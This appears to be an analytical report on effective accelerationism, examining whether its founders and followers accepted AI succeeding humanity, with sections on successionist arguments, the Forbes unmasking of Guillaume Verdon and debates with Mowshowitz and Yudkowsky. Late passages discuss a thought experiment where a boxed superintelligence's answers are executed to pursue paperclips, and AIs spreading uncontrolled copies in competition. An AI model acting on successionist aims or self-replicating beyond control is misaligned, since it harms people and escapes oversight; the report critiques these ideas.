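Beff Jezos said "We want AIs that work for humans" while attacking a popular meme that draws a language model as a tentacled monster wearing a smiling mask. He argued that GPT is "a representation of us", so anyone who sees a monster there must think that humans are monsters. He also claimed that e/acc was more in favour of alignment than many of its opponents, who in his view had given up on it.

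The first of these remarks, though about products, is among the clearest human-centred statements either founder made under a pseudonym. Beff Jezos said that as an engineer he naturally wanted AI to work, and suggested that "alignment" might be the wrong word for what he had in mind. The remark about GPT is stranger. If a language model represents humanity, a civilisation of its descendants might seem to carry humanity on, and someone who believed this could accept human extinction more easily than someone who saw the models as tools. Beff Jezos did not draw that conclusion in the Space.

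Grimes also suggested slowing AI slightly and speeding up human intelligence through better schools, genetic selection and brain-computer implants. The friendly reply, attributed to Beff Jezos on diyhpl.us, was that human augmentation was "a massive opportunity" and that people should accelerate every path by which consciousness could spread to the stars, since e/acc is "substrate agnostic". But capitalism would determine how much to invest in each path, and "if it's less useful, you assign less".

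Beff seems to address Beff in this turn, so part of it may belong to another speaker. But the argument matches what Beff Jezos had told Andreessen nine days earlier, and it is probably his. He wanted enhanced humans to have a chance, and he would let the market determine how big a chance. Grimes instead wanted humans to get a head start because they were human, a reason that doesn't affect a market unless somebody pays for it.

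She tried again, pointing out that evolution, which Beff Jezos had compared to markets, had already produced six mass extinctions. Bayeslord began an answer about fluctuations "away from the average growth" and broke off. It sounds like the start of an argument that life as a whole recovered and kept growing. That is true, but the dinosaurs still died out, and a person worried about human extinction is asking whether one particular species will survive.

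### Successors and deaths

No founder said in either Space that he would welcome a world without people. Critics have attributed that view to the founders mainly because of the manifesto and hearsay such as @growing_daniel's story about the meetup.

The founders' denials were also somewhat indirect. On 3 March, Andreessen asked what could make the argument over AI turn physically violent, and bayeslord answered, "I disavow any and all physical violence in the name of e/acc." The answer concerned what supporters should do to other people, at a time when the founders were joking nervously that their opponents might hunt down AI researchers. Bayeslord was not asked about violence by machines and did not mention it.

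Grimes mentioned a tweet from a few days before her Space in which one of the founders wrote something like "acceleration or skynet". Skynet is the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Alarmed people had sent her the tweet as proof that e/acc's supporters had lost their minds. But if she remembered it correctly, the founder was presenting acceleration as the way to avoid Skynet, and so assumed that extermination would be bad. The people who were alarmed seem to have reacted to the word "skynet" and missed what the tweet meant.

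The closest thing to an explicit denial is second-hand. After Forbes named Verdon, someone defending Beff Jezos online reported that he didn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value than a world with more. The defender gave no date or link for the remark. Beff Jezos may well have said it, because it fits the founders' writing, in which the loss of consciousness is the worst thing that can happen.

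The remark is weak reassurance for two reasons. First, the fact that an outcome would be bad doesn't make it unlikely, unless something steers the world away from bad outcomes. The defender thought that Beff Jezos trusted markets to do this, since killing billions of customers and workers would be an enormous economic loss. That may hold while people still earn and spend most of the money. Second, the reasoning counts only against a murderous AI that feels nothing. There are about eight billion human minds. If conscious machines killed all of them and then ran eighty billion minds, the world would contain ten times as many conscious minds and, on this reasoning, be worth more.

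The same defender accepted part of this, saying that e/acc supporters would be glad conscious AI survived if an asteroid wiped out humanity or people stopped having enough children. Many people who love humanity could agree, because in those cases nobody has to choose between humanity and conscious AI.

### Jokes, persona and vagueness

The founders made all of these statements under pseudonyms. They enjoyed provoking people and have since given several accounts of how seriously they meant what they said.

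Bayeslord told Andreessen that the founders had "minimized the legibility" of their ideas, and called this unintentional. But in December 2023, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon said that the founders would hide "deep truths within a package of humor and memes" and had "purposefully camouflaged" the message, because a serious person finds it hard to argue with a cartoon frog. The two accounts may describe different habits, since Bayeslord was explaining why the founders never wrote long arguments and Verdon was explaining why they told jokes. Either way, if a critic quotes a harsh post, one supporter can say that it was a joke while another goes on treating it as doctrine.

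Verdon called this style meta-irony and said the fun was in leaving people unsure whether the posters were serious. His example was their habit of calling thermodynamics their god. Because readers can't tell from such a post alone whether the writer was serious, the writer can claim years later to have been serious or joking, whichever is convenient.

Verdon also gave two explanations for using a pseudonym. In the Space with Grimes, speaking as Beff Jezos, he said that the founders were engineers at big technology companies who made anonymous accounts to state their "true opinions" without a public relations department censoring them. Nine months later, under his own name, he told Fridman that he used to extrapolate his thoughts to "a bit more extreme". He said he had wanted relief from the pressure of answering for every word, and he compared a second account to taking a position in a debate.

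Verdon's later explanation, that he had been exaggerating, was useful to him. By then he was publicly running a company, and it distanced him from his old tweets. The earlier explanation was useful too, since a movement attracts more followers if its leaders claim to say what others dare not. The later account is more believable because Verdon added something that a man who only wanted to disown his posts would have left out. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had once thought of Beff as just a character, but that the two identities had begun to merge in his mind before Forbes exposed him, and that the character was now part of him.

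To "extrapolate" a view is to extend it in the same direction. If Beff Jezos wrote with delight about intelligence leaving biology behind, Verdon may have felt a milder version of that delight, but it would be odd if he had secretly felt the reverse. Even taken at face value, then, the exaggeration defence can support the reading that Verdon was merely interested in AI successors or accepted them, but not that he wanted to keep humans in charge.

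Both founders' comments on how they packaged their ideas suggest that readers should look past a post's swagger and take the claim underneath seriously. Beff Jezos told Grimes that posts needed "high memetic fitness", meaning they had to spread well, but that there was "something thoughtful at the core". According to *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023), he also held that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. Bayeslord insisted that the founders started with beliefs and then made them catchy, and never picked a belief because it was catchy.

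Defenders usually give the harsh posts less weight because they were performance, but the same reasoning applies to the cheerful ones. Beff Jezos told Andreessen that the founders had designed e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". Bayeslord told Grimes that humanity had the capacity to overcome its challenges, and that "we have to remain optimistic, no matter what", because pessimism would bring about the disaster it predicted. People who think this way have a reason to sound hopeful whatever they privately expect, so their optimism is poor evidence that they thought people would survive.

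Remarks that the speaker's audience might not welcome are a better guide to what the founders believed. Beff Jezos risked nothing by saying "Nailed it", since he was agreeing with an admired investor. But he told his guest Grimes that e/acc was substrate agnostic just after she had asked him to put human intelligence first. Bayeslord praised Anthropic's "great work" on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, even though the founders had built their following by mocking people who worried about AI safety. By this measure, the founders were sincere both in their indifference to what minds are made of and in wanting the AI systems of their own time to be understandable and obedient. Those views are compatible while AI systems need to obey, but they leave open what should happen when the systems no longer need to.

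The persona also affected how people understood the founders. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a review of a later debate with Connor Leahy, a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, called the man in the debate "the Good Jezos" because he was so unlike his tweets. Grimes had noticed the same gap in March 2023. She warned the founders that they were used to fans who followed every post, while newcomers would see only the most viral one and miss the nuance. She advised them to open new anonymous accounts if they wanted to keep joking. Beff Jezos refused to tone anything down. "Now that it has traction, now we have to pull our punches?" he asked. "I don't know about that."

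Beff Jezos had less and less reason to expect readers to know what he meant. Baker-White reports that Musk had praised his memes with a row of flame emojis and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had sparred with him on Twitter. In October 2023, MacColl (2023), in *‘It’s a Cult’*, described the investor Martin Shkreli, Garry Tan and a co-founder of the software company Notion waiting to hear him speak. They were gazing up at his avatar, a cartoon of a shirtless man with gleaming abdominal muscles against a swirling galaxy.

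## Allied posters and followers, from human-centred optimists to successionists

By autumn 2023 the e/acc label had spread well beyond the people who listened to the founders' late-night talks. Users added it to their Twitter names, a practice one user called "pronouns for tech people", according to Studio Dirt. Anyone could do this without having read the manifesto. Daniel Bashir, an engineer who helps to edit The Gradient, a publication on AI research, told Studio Dirt that the keenest adopters tied their identities to being "builders" or founders. Identifying this way does not indicate whether they wanted humanity to survive in the long term.

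Critics who quote Beff Jezos on the biological substrate and call it the e/acc view therefore risk attributing to thousands of people an opinion they never held. Likewise, a follower may sincerely insist that e/acc is only about cheap energy and better medicine, but that is little evidence of what Beff Jezos thought.

### AI as a tool for people

In March 2023, Marc Andreessen told the founders that he wasn't sure he counted as a full effective accelerationist. That October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, Andreessen argued that regulation had stagnated and demoralised human ingenuity, and that the only viable path was to develop new technology faster, above all AI. He named Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. His list of saints also includes Adam Smith and Nick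 Land, who would probably disagree about what an economy is for, so being on it shows Andreessen's admiration but doesn't commit him to everything that person has written.

Andreessen was more definite about human survival than the founders. When he and Masad wondered aloud whether technocapital might come to work for itself, neither founder said whom it would serve. Andreessen answered in his own manifesto that the machine is pro-human and works for people, and he argued that slowing AI down would cost lives that AI could have saved. Both claims give a reason to prefer a future with humans in it, but the first is a factual claim that could prove false. If machines began to work only for themselves, Andreessen's stated values would give him grounds to object, whereas the July 2022 manifesto would give Beff Jezos none.

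Many people probably first encountered e/acc through Andreessen's version. The Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI* describes him and Martin Shkreli as perhaps the movement's most famous proponents.

Garry Tan is harder to place. Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that he put "e/acc" in his social media bio and invested in Verdon's company, Extropic. She lists him among several "tech heavyweights" who have joined the movement, just after describing e/acc as a drive to advance AI even at humanity's expense. But she quotes nothing from Tan about human survival, and the bio and the investment are weak evidence of his view. Extropic hopes to build the world's most efficient computers, and an investor might back that for the returns. Samuel also cites a post in which Sam Altman, who heads a rival company, told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate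 me", but that is a boast about speed and doesn't address human survival.

People who liked the label could also applaud someone who openly feared human extinction. In an essay in late November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wanted to develop technologies that protect people, such as defences against pandemics, faster than those that favour attackers. He worried that humans might end up as the pets of machines and suggested brain-computer interfaces to help them keep up. Andreessen called the essay "self-recommending", according to *AI #40*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. Mowshowitz suspected that Buterin's reputation and the letters "acc" were enough to win accelerationists' approval. Even so, none of them seems to have objected that Buterin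 cared too much about humans.

### People who think the danger is small

Some supporters want AI to advance quickly because they think it very unlikely to kill everyone. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points to prevent as many deaths on average. Verdon has put the total risk at "zero or near zero", and anyone who agrees will think that delay kills people without making anyone safer. But someone who thinks a year of safety work would lower the risk by a full percentage point will want the delay, because by that estimate it would save 80 million lives on average.

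These two people disagree about the facts but share a goal, since both judge outcomes by their effect on human lives. Accelerationists of this kind accept a risk of extinction much as drivers accept a risk of crashing, but they would not be content with extinction itself.

Someone who thinks AI poses little danger may also be much less concerned about humanity's place in the world. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer outside e/acc, is an example, and readers of *AI #40* argued over what he meant. In a 2023 interview he said the AI arms race was not "remotely as existential a threat as the good old nuclear warheads". His motto is that AI makes human lives "longer & healthier & easier". But he has also asked people to think of humanity as "a small stepping stone, not the last one" on the universe's path to greater complexity. He has said our best protection from superior machines will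 be that they take as little interest in us as we do in ants.

One reader objected that the stepping-stone remark doesn't imply extinction, since humans could live in a world that also contains more complex things. Another replied that extinction requires two further assumptions, that more capable beings end up in control and that humans don't survive the loss of control for long. The second reader believed both, but Schmidhuber may not. Unless he does, he can look forward to successors without expecting humans to die out. His comparison with ants is less comforting than he seems to intend, because although ants have survived us very well as a family of species, builders pour concrete without checking for nests.

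### Palladium's "honest extinctionists"

On 3 November 2023, Palladium published an essay that opens by asking whether machines should exterminate and fully replace humanity. The essayist had asked accelerationists this question and sorted them into two camps. "Naive optimists" said that technology had always been good and that AI, as the ultimate technology, would be the best yet. When pressed on how anyone would control it, they often seemed uninterested in whether their view was true. "Honest extinctionists" thought that technology had served humans well only because humans had a monopoly on intelligence. They expected AGI to break that monopoly and take humanity's place, and thought we "might as well accelerate into it".

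The essayist describes these conversations without naming anyone from either camp or giving a count. The only thinker the essay names as embracing extinction is Nick Land, who was writing about it decades before e/acc existed. So the essay is some evidence that there were extinctionists among accelerationists in 2023, but readers can't check who they were, whether they used the e/acc label or exactly what they said.

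The sorting is also open to question. Some of the extinctionists told the essayist that "we" would have to improve somehow to survive. The essayist counted this as extinction, although people who want humans to enhance themselves to keep up are hoping for merger. Others in the camp sound resigned. They expected machines to win and saw no point in resisting, but they might be delighted to learn that humans would survive.

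The division also rests on the essayist's belief that AGI, if it is possible, is deadly. If so, anyone who supports AGI must either have failed to think it through or be willing to see humanity end. An accelerationist with a good argument that AGI is safe would fit neither group. The essayist asked for such arguments and reports hearing none, but elsewhere in the essay makes the more modest claim that many who used the e/acc label didn't take AGI seriously and treated it as a political totem, a way of siding with the technology industry against people who wanted to regulate it.

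### The 15% figure

In December 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Beff Jezos himself would accept human extinction, but wrote that surveys showed only a small minority of people with e/acc in their Twitter profiles agreed with Jezos, "perhaps roughly 15%". He didn't say which surveys. The most likely source is a Twitter poll by Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, which Mowshowitz had discussed a week earlier in *AI #40*.

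Eth asked people who identified as e/acc to choose between several positions, which Mowshowitz calls A, B and C. The original poll has not turned up and the newsletter doesn't quote it, so the options have to be inferred from Mowshowitz's comments. Those who chose A accepted human extinction. Mowshowitz thought anyone who chose B either didn't really believe in AGI or wasn't making sense, and he called C "at least a sane thing to say".

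About 200 people, or 11%, chose A, so roughly 1,800 people answered. Mowshowitz counted over a thousand votes against extinction. If about 500 people took neither side, for instance by pressing a button that only displayed the results, then excluding them would raise the share who accepted extinction to 200 out of 1,300, a little over 15%. Mowshowitz may have calculated his figure this way, or he may have remembered the 11% loosely or had another survey in mind.

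The poll's sample was far from random. A random sample of 1,800 e/acc followers would have given a result accurate to within about one and a half percentage points, but this poll reached people who followed Eth or saw a repost, and anybody could claim to be e/acc. Opponents had a motive to choose A, because a high figure would embarrass the movement. Some followers would also have answered as a joke, since they enjoyed leaving outsiders unsure whether they were serious. The figure for A could also be too low if committed posthumanists didn't follow Eth or didn't answer his polls.

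The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, thought 200 votes for extinction was a lot. Mowshowitz thought 11% could seem high or low and pointed to the thousand votes on the other side. The poll partly supports both views. Some people favoured extinction, at least when it took only an anonymous click, but this was far from the general view among people who called themselves e/acc. The poll can't establish exactly what share of the movement held it, whether 11% or 15%.

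The followers were still hard to survey in 2026. In *What is up with e/acc*, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, asked whether there were even many of them. She had spoken to about three, and each seemed to have highly unorthodox views of their own. She wrote that the movement seemed at different times to hope that AI would destroy us because it was better than us, and to believe that AI would be too ordinary to do any harm. One person could not easily believe both, but anyone can adopt the label, so the followers can include people with either view.

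### Successionists outside e/acc

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity. Several of its best-known supporters have no evident link to e/acc. In 2015, seven years before the movement began, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk, unlike Page, didn't want digital minds to take over. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* cites Page as someone untroubled by human extinction so long as posthuman beings replace us. It contrasts this outlook with that of philosophical pessimists, who want no successors.

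In the July 2025 article *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Émile Torres argues that "pro-extinctionism" is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. The article doesn't mention e/acc. It begins with an interview in which Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel answered "Uh", then "Well, I don't know". After Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel said that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said "Yes."

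What Thiel said next at least partly explains why he hesitated over a question most people would find easy. He wanted people to become immortal and to remake their hearts and minds as well as their bodies. Someone who hopes for that much change has an honest reason to ask what counts as the human race. He also rejected the more radical option of uploading, saying he would rather have his body than a computer program that simulated him. In this report's terms, he is a transhumanist who wants people now alive to survive, and Torres accepts that Thiel doesn't seem to favour replacement by independent AI.

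Torres nevertheless counts Thiel's view as pro-extinctionist, because beings so altered would no longer belong to our species. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who cares only about preventing final extinction is content with legacy survival, yet can still promise to save "humanity" if the word includes our successors. But not everyone who foresees a changed species wants the present one gone. If our descendants alter themselves a little in each generation, *Homo sapiens* may end without anyone dying as a result.

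Torres also doubts that uploading would save anyone. Computers could run two copies of an uploaded mind, one in France and one in China, and Torres argues that a person can't be in both places at once, so neither copy is you. If that is right, merging with AI through uploading is a form of replacement. The argument is strongest against scanning a brain and starting up a copy. It is weaker against swapping neurons for artificial ones a few at a time, because then there is only one continuous mind.

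The other people Torres quotes also differ more than their shared label suggests. The statement attributed to Page, that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, is Max Tegmark's summary of what he heard Page argue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading opponent of e/acc and of building superintelligent AI, said he would accept the loss of humanity "if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable way" to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He expects that present methods won't produce such superintelligences. Still, his thought experiment went further than either e/acc founder did in their 2023 Spaces, which suggests that people's views on AI successors don't reliably predict their views on how fast AI should be developed.

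Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is an outright successionist. He wants AGI to become a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it control the government and decide the future of life. He held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025 and another at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Samuel, who attended the New York event for Vox, met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be okay if humans didn't survive, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A biologist preferred humans to merge with AI, but expected only a select group of people to make it through.

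Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. Her evidence shows that it has reached influential workplaces, but employees at a symposium don't speak for their employers, and some attendees were transhumanists who hoped to preserve a version of humanity. Faggella seemed to think the view was rare. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella said Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed.

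### The case for a successor

The best argument for successionism starts from substrate neutrality, the idea that a mind's worth doesn't depend on the material it runs on. If a machine can be happy, its happiness counts as much as ours. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, adds that resources are finite. If the resources needed for one human life could support ten artificial lives, each at least as good, then people who chose to have a human child would be giving up ten happy beings to get one. Shiller concludes that "the beneficent thing to do" would then be to make our children artificial. This needn't involve any killing, since people would stop having babies and the last generation could die of old age in great comfort. Faggella makes a similar case with an image close to Swarthy's "light of consciousness". He compares humanity to a torch and says we should care more about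 the flame it carries than about the torch itself.

Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". A successionist can answer that the machines would be valuable to themselves, and that there would be more of them. But her reply does show something odd in Shiller's reasoning, which treats people as containers for good experiences. If only the total amount of good experience mattered, parents should be willing to exchange their daughter for a happier child, or for two. Most would refuse because they love their daughter, and the other children don't exist, so they lose nothing by never being born. Someone can care about humanity in the same way without believing that brain cells are better than silicon.

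The machines might also not feel anything. If so, humanity would have given up its future for nothing, and no one would be left to notice the mistake. The founders claimed that natural selection disfavours zombies, meaning intelligences without consciousness, but they gave little argument for this. Extinction is permanent, and a century's delay would matter little to a civilisation meant to last for billions of years, so people who are unsure can wait for better evidence.

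Scarcity is the weakest premise. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines could leave the whole planet to humans, still use almost all the Sun's light, and then move on to other stars. Beff Jezos and bayeslord made much the same point in 2022, writing that most free energy lies beyond the solar system. A strict maximiser would still want the last billionth, because that light could support more minds too. Anyone less strict can welcome a vast machine civilisation and also want humans to keep living on Earth. Whether the machines would let humans keep it is a separate question, and Shiller's argument gives them a reason not to.

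## The unmasking in December 2023 and the dispute over what Beff Jezos believed

Unlike Daniel Faggella, who argues for AI successors under his own name, Beff Jezos had never said plainly whether he wanted them, and until the end of November 2023 he appeared in public only as a cartoon and a voice. On Friday, 1 December, Emily Baker-White of Forbes reported that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon. Within days, he had a company to promote in public, and strangers were arguing over whether he wanted everyone dead.

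### How Forbes found him

The Forbes reporters identified him mainly by his voice. Beff Jezos had talked for many hours in Twitter Spaces and Verdon had given talks as a physicist, so Forbes could use audio analysis to compare the voices. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast later that month that the reporters had also searched company filings with the US financial regulator and looked at his private Facebook account. He said the first reporter had only some of the information, but then Forbes staff pooled their notes and "now they had way too much".

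Nothing public had connected Verdon's name with his company, Extropic, or with Beff Jezos. He had become used to secrecy at X, Google's experimental laboratory, where he couldn't discuss his projects even with other Google employees, and he kept up the habit after he left. Forbes uncovered both links and contacted Extropic's investors, who messaged Verdon to ask what he was going to do. This frightened him because, as he told Fridman, a start-up founder's only real bosses are his investors.

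The reporters told Verdon that his identity was a matter of public interest. He had just reached 50,000 followers and thought that was a low bar for public interest. In *Thot Police*, published the next day in his newsletter Pirate Wires, Mike Solana agreed that a man with so little power was not a proper target. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Beff Jezos's ideas might get everyone killed, condemned Forbes and wrote that he had seen nobody defend it. The article was more defensible than either of them allowed, because Beff Jezos had campaigned against AI regulation while Verdon was building a company to make AI hardware, and the account's followers had no way of knowing that.

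Verdon gave Forbes an interview, which Solana says he did under "extreme emotional duress". According to Studio Dirt, he told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of his online persona was "what gets algorithmically amplified". These remarks describe his temperament, and a gentle person could still expect machines to replace humanity and think it no great loss. Solana quotes Baker-White's summary that Beff Jezos wanted growth, technology and capitalism "at the expense of nearly anything else". The remarks that Studio Dirt and Solana report from the article don't settle whether "nearly anything" included human beings.

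Verdon said he confirmed his identity because the reporters "had me cornered". The New Atlantis prints a photograph he posted under his real name the day after the article came out. Solana thought Verdon had made a mistake by cooperating, since without him Forbes would have had little more than the name of a man most people had never heard of. Mowshowitz thought Verdon had handled it well by admitting everything, declaring victory and promoting his start-up. The account's audience grew, and Studio Dirt put its following at 67,100 shortly after the unmasking.

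### Extropic's launch

On Monday, 4 December, Extropic (2023) announced that it had raised $14.1 million in seed funding, the first substantial money a start-up takes from investors. SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build ‘physics-based computing’ hardware for generative AI* (2023) reported the same day that the investment firm Kindred Ventures led the round. The individual backers included Garry Tan, who had put the e/acc label in his biography; Amjad Masad, who had talked with the founders in the Space of 3 March; and Balaji Srinivasan, whose idea of network states the manifesto praises.

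Extropic wants to build computers that use the random jitter in electronic circuits, which ordinary chips spend energy suppressing. The December announcement contains little engineering, and its news was the funding, the team and Verdon himself. TechPowerUp (2024) reported in March that the company had made a prototype superconducting processor, and described this as its emergence from stealth.

The announcement was written in the style of Beff Jezos. It opens as a transmission from the future and describes the funding as a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine", which suggests the company was not trying to distance itself from its founder's alter ego. The "ultimate substrate" for generative AI that it describes is a product, and nothing in the announcement addresses whether silicon minds should succeed biological ones.

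Extropic's pitch departs from the philosophy in one respect. The founders measured the progress of civilisation by the energy it used, while Extropic promised computers so efficient that the world could run AI without a massive increase in energy production. These positions are compatible if cheaper computing leads people to do far more of it. But an investor can back Extropic for its efficient computers without having heard of the founders' views on energy.

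### The New York Times

Verdon gave the New York Times no statement on human survival. Kevin Roose reported in *The Automation Race*, his column for the paper that December, that Verdon had declined an interview and joked that he had "had enough media exposure for one week". But on 8 December Verdon told his side of the unmasking in Upstream's *E36* (2023), a podcast episode on which bayeslord also appeared. Solana had just urged people in technology to stop talking to journalists who wanted to destroy them, and to use the many other ways of reaching the public.

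Roose therefore had to describe the movement's view of humanity from other material. He opened with a November party at a San Francisco nightclub, where Grimes played a DJ set under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". Like the tweet about acceleration or Skynet that had alarmed Grimes's friends, the slogan presents speed as the way to stay alive. He also quoted Verdon, who had said in a Twitter Space earlier that year that he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

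The passage about "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms" mattered most for Verdon's reputation. Roose attributed it to a manifesto by e/acc's founders and named two of them, bayeslord and Based Beff Jezos. The line very probably comes from Swarthy's post, so Times readers may have credited Verdon with words he didn't write. Roose then remarked that most people "want to keep the life-forms we already have". Roose drew that contrast himself, though the passage's writer might have mentioned existing life-forms if he had been worried about them.

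Roose also quoted Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT who directs a safety advocacy group. Park called e/acc "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI". He was describing the movement as a whole, and the article did not include a reply from Verdon to this criticism.

### Did he want everyone to die?

Mowshowitz gave the harshest reading in a long post about Beff Jezos, written within days of the Forbes article. He concluded that Jezos supported things Jezos himself thought likely to kill all humans, was openly fine with that, and "believes that would be good, actually". He thought only about 15% of Jezos's followers agreed with this view.

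This combines a claim about what Jezos expected with a claim about what he valued. The first is hard to find in anything he wrote. The 2022 manifesto gives no odds of human extinction, and the one estimate that Torres quotes from Verdon is "zero or near zero". Mowshowitz thinks that machines much smarter than people would probably leave nobody alive, so he sees wanting them as soon as possible as support for human extinction. But that forecast is Mowshowitz's. Jezos may have supported building such machines without expecting them to cause extinction, and misjudging the danger would not mean that he wanted it to happen.

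The second claim has more support, but not enough. Jezos calls loyalty to the human form parochial and invites readers to side with the evolutionary fork, so he at least accepts the idea of successors to humanity. But he has not said that he would be glad if eight billion people died. One reader of the post replied that one of Jezos's tweets implied "some trans-humanist position, not necessarily extinction".

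Elsewhere in the same post, Mowshowitz made a weaker claim that is easier to defend. He thought Baker-White's phrase about "nearly anything else" was fair, and that Jezos would put growth ahead of almost everything, "including the risk of human extinction". That would mean Jezos accepted the risk of extinction, not that he wanted it to happen. The manifesto supports this weaker claim fairly well, since it responds to fears of extinction by saying that stagnation is worse.

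Before Verdon debated Connor Leahy, Mowshowitz had been "rather confident" that Jezos would accept his description. He became less sure afterward. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, he wrote that there seemed to be several versions of Verdon, from a reasonable one to the abusive one on Twitter, and that "we cannot know" which was real.

### Yudkowsky's reading

Eliezer Yudkowsky considered whether to debate Beff Jezos and wondered what they would debate. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky thought that they did not seem to disagree about which actions would lead to which outcomes, but that he would call a future in which AI had replaced humanity terrible and Jezos would call it good.

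Yudkowsky and Beff Jezos did disagree about outcomes, so evidence about how AI behaves is relevant to their dispute. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence built by present methods to kill everyone and replace us with nothing of value. The founders had claimed that nature would weed out unfeeling "zombies". Even if both men foresaw a galaxy full of machines, Yudkowsky foresaw machines that were not conscious, an outcome Beff Jezos had called impossible or at least unlikely. They might have agreed that it would be a catastrophe.

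In the replies to Mowshowitz, one reader quoted a passage, very likely Yudkowsky's, describing when an accelerationist would have a real factual disagreement with him. The accelerationist would have to predict that AIs built on almost any design would care about other minds for their own sake, forbid slavery, and raise to their own level every human who asked for it and nobody who didn't. The accelerationist would also have to "back off" if convinced that this prediction was false.

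The reader who quoted it said that, with some caveats, this was "pretty much what I actually believe". So at least one person on that side held a hopeful prediction and didn't want humanity gone. Beff Jezos had made the part of the prediction about consciousness, but he had not said that the machines would care about people or named a discovery that would make him back off.

The readers then argued over the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. If it is false, very intelligent machines might be kind simply because they are intelligent. One reader tried to show that we wouldn't be safe even if every superintelligence were kind. Someone could put one in a simulation, describe a situation to it, and ask what a machine that cared only about making paperclips would do. They could have a second system outside the simulation carry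 out the answer, then wipe the first one's memory and ask again. The whole arrangement would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill, even though the mind inside it was kind.

A kind superintelligence might see through the trick and refuse to answer. The argument also proves only that a dangerous system could exist, not that an AI company is likely to build one, so the reader ended by asking what training would produce.

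Another exchange in the thread is more relevant to e/acc, whose founders trusted competition to produce good results. One reader argued that a sensible AI would never make copies of itself that could change their goals, because the copies might later fight it. Another replied that in a competitive world, AIs that careful would lose to less careful ones. The first reader accepted the point and added it to a list of reasons why uncontrolled competition is deadly.

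### The case for the defence

A reader's friend wrote the fullest defence of Beff Jezos in those replies. The reader had shared Mowshowitz's post on Discord, a chat service, and pasted in the friend's response with permission. The friend belonged to neither camp and would not agree to have their mind uploaded without first doing a reversible test of artificial neurons.

The friend who reported Beff Jezos's remark that a world with less consciousness would have lower value also trusted markets to prevent a massacre. The friend described e/acc as an "alignment by default" philosophy, the view that AI will turn out well without special effort, and called it a smear to say that e/acc's founder was fine with murderous machines.

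The point about consciousness is a good answer to Mowshowitz. If conscious minds have value whatever they are made of, then killing eight billion of them is bad, and Beff Jezos couldn't consistently call it good in itself. Another reader made a similar point, calling the charge that Jezos didn't care about consciousness "literally entirely false".

The manifesto contains no promise that people will remain useful to markets. The friend had to add that premise to conclude that Beff Jezos's position was safe for humans, and Mowshowitz likewise had to add his own forecast to conclude that it was murderous.

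Both read too much into the line about having no allegiance to the biological substrate. Combined with the value the founders place on consciousness, the line implies that a human death is a loss, but that a new mind of another kind can make up for it. Mowshowitz left out the loss, while the friend left out that other minds could make up for it, which is the part that should worry people. The line is about what minds are made of, so establishing whether Beff Jezos expected or wanted other minds to replace humans would require a statement about people.

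The friend also accused effective altruists of inconsistency. Many of them think that suffering counts equally in a shrimp or a person and that we should do as much good as possible. The friend argued that they should therefore agree that humanity isn't special. Someone else had told the friend that the quarrel looked like "transhumanist infighting". Yudkowsky's willingness to sacrifice humanity for sufficiently good successors lends this some support. But a person can hold that view and still oppose building AI quickly, for fear that the successors we actually get won't be happy or even conscious. One reader applied this worry to e/acc, writing that the first AGI probably won't be conscious, so a movement that wants to preserve the light of consciousness has a reason to slow down.

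### "Just a funny meme"

Solana thought the whole discussion absurd. He called e/acc "a funny, technologically progressive meme" and "not even a movement", and said hostile journalists attacked it because Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had liked it. He described Beff Jezos as a benign man enthusiastic about technology.

Mowshowitz called this gaslighting. He replied that memes don't write several manifestos, put badges of loyalty in people's bios or declare everyone who disagrees an enemy. One of his readers pointed out that groups of people who share a meme do all these things, and thought there was little to gain from arguing over the word.

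Solana may well have been right about many of the people who called themselves e/acc, who meant little more by it than enthusiasm for technology and dislike of regulation. But their views don't show what Verdon believed, and he had published an argument from thermodynamics about where intelligence was going. He also doesn't accept that e/acc was only a joke. On the podcast Manifold in 2026, he called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character" but denied that he had been role-playing, and he described e/acc as "like philosophy".

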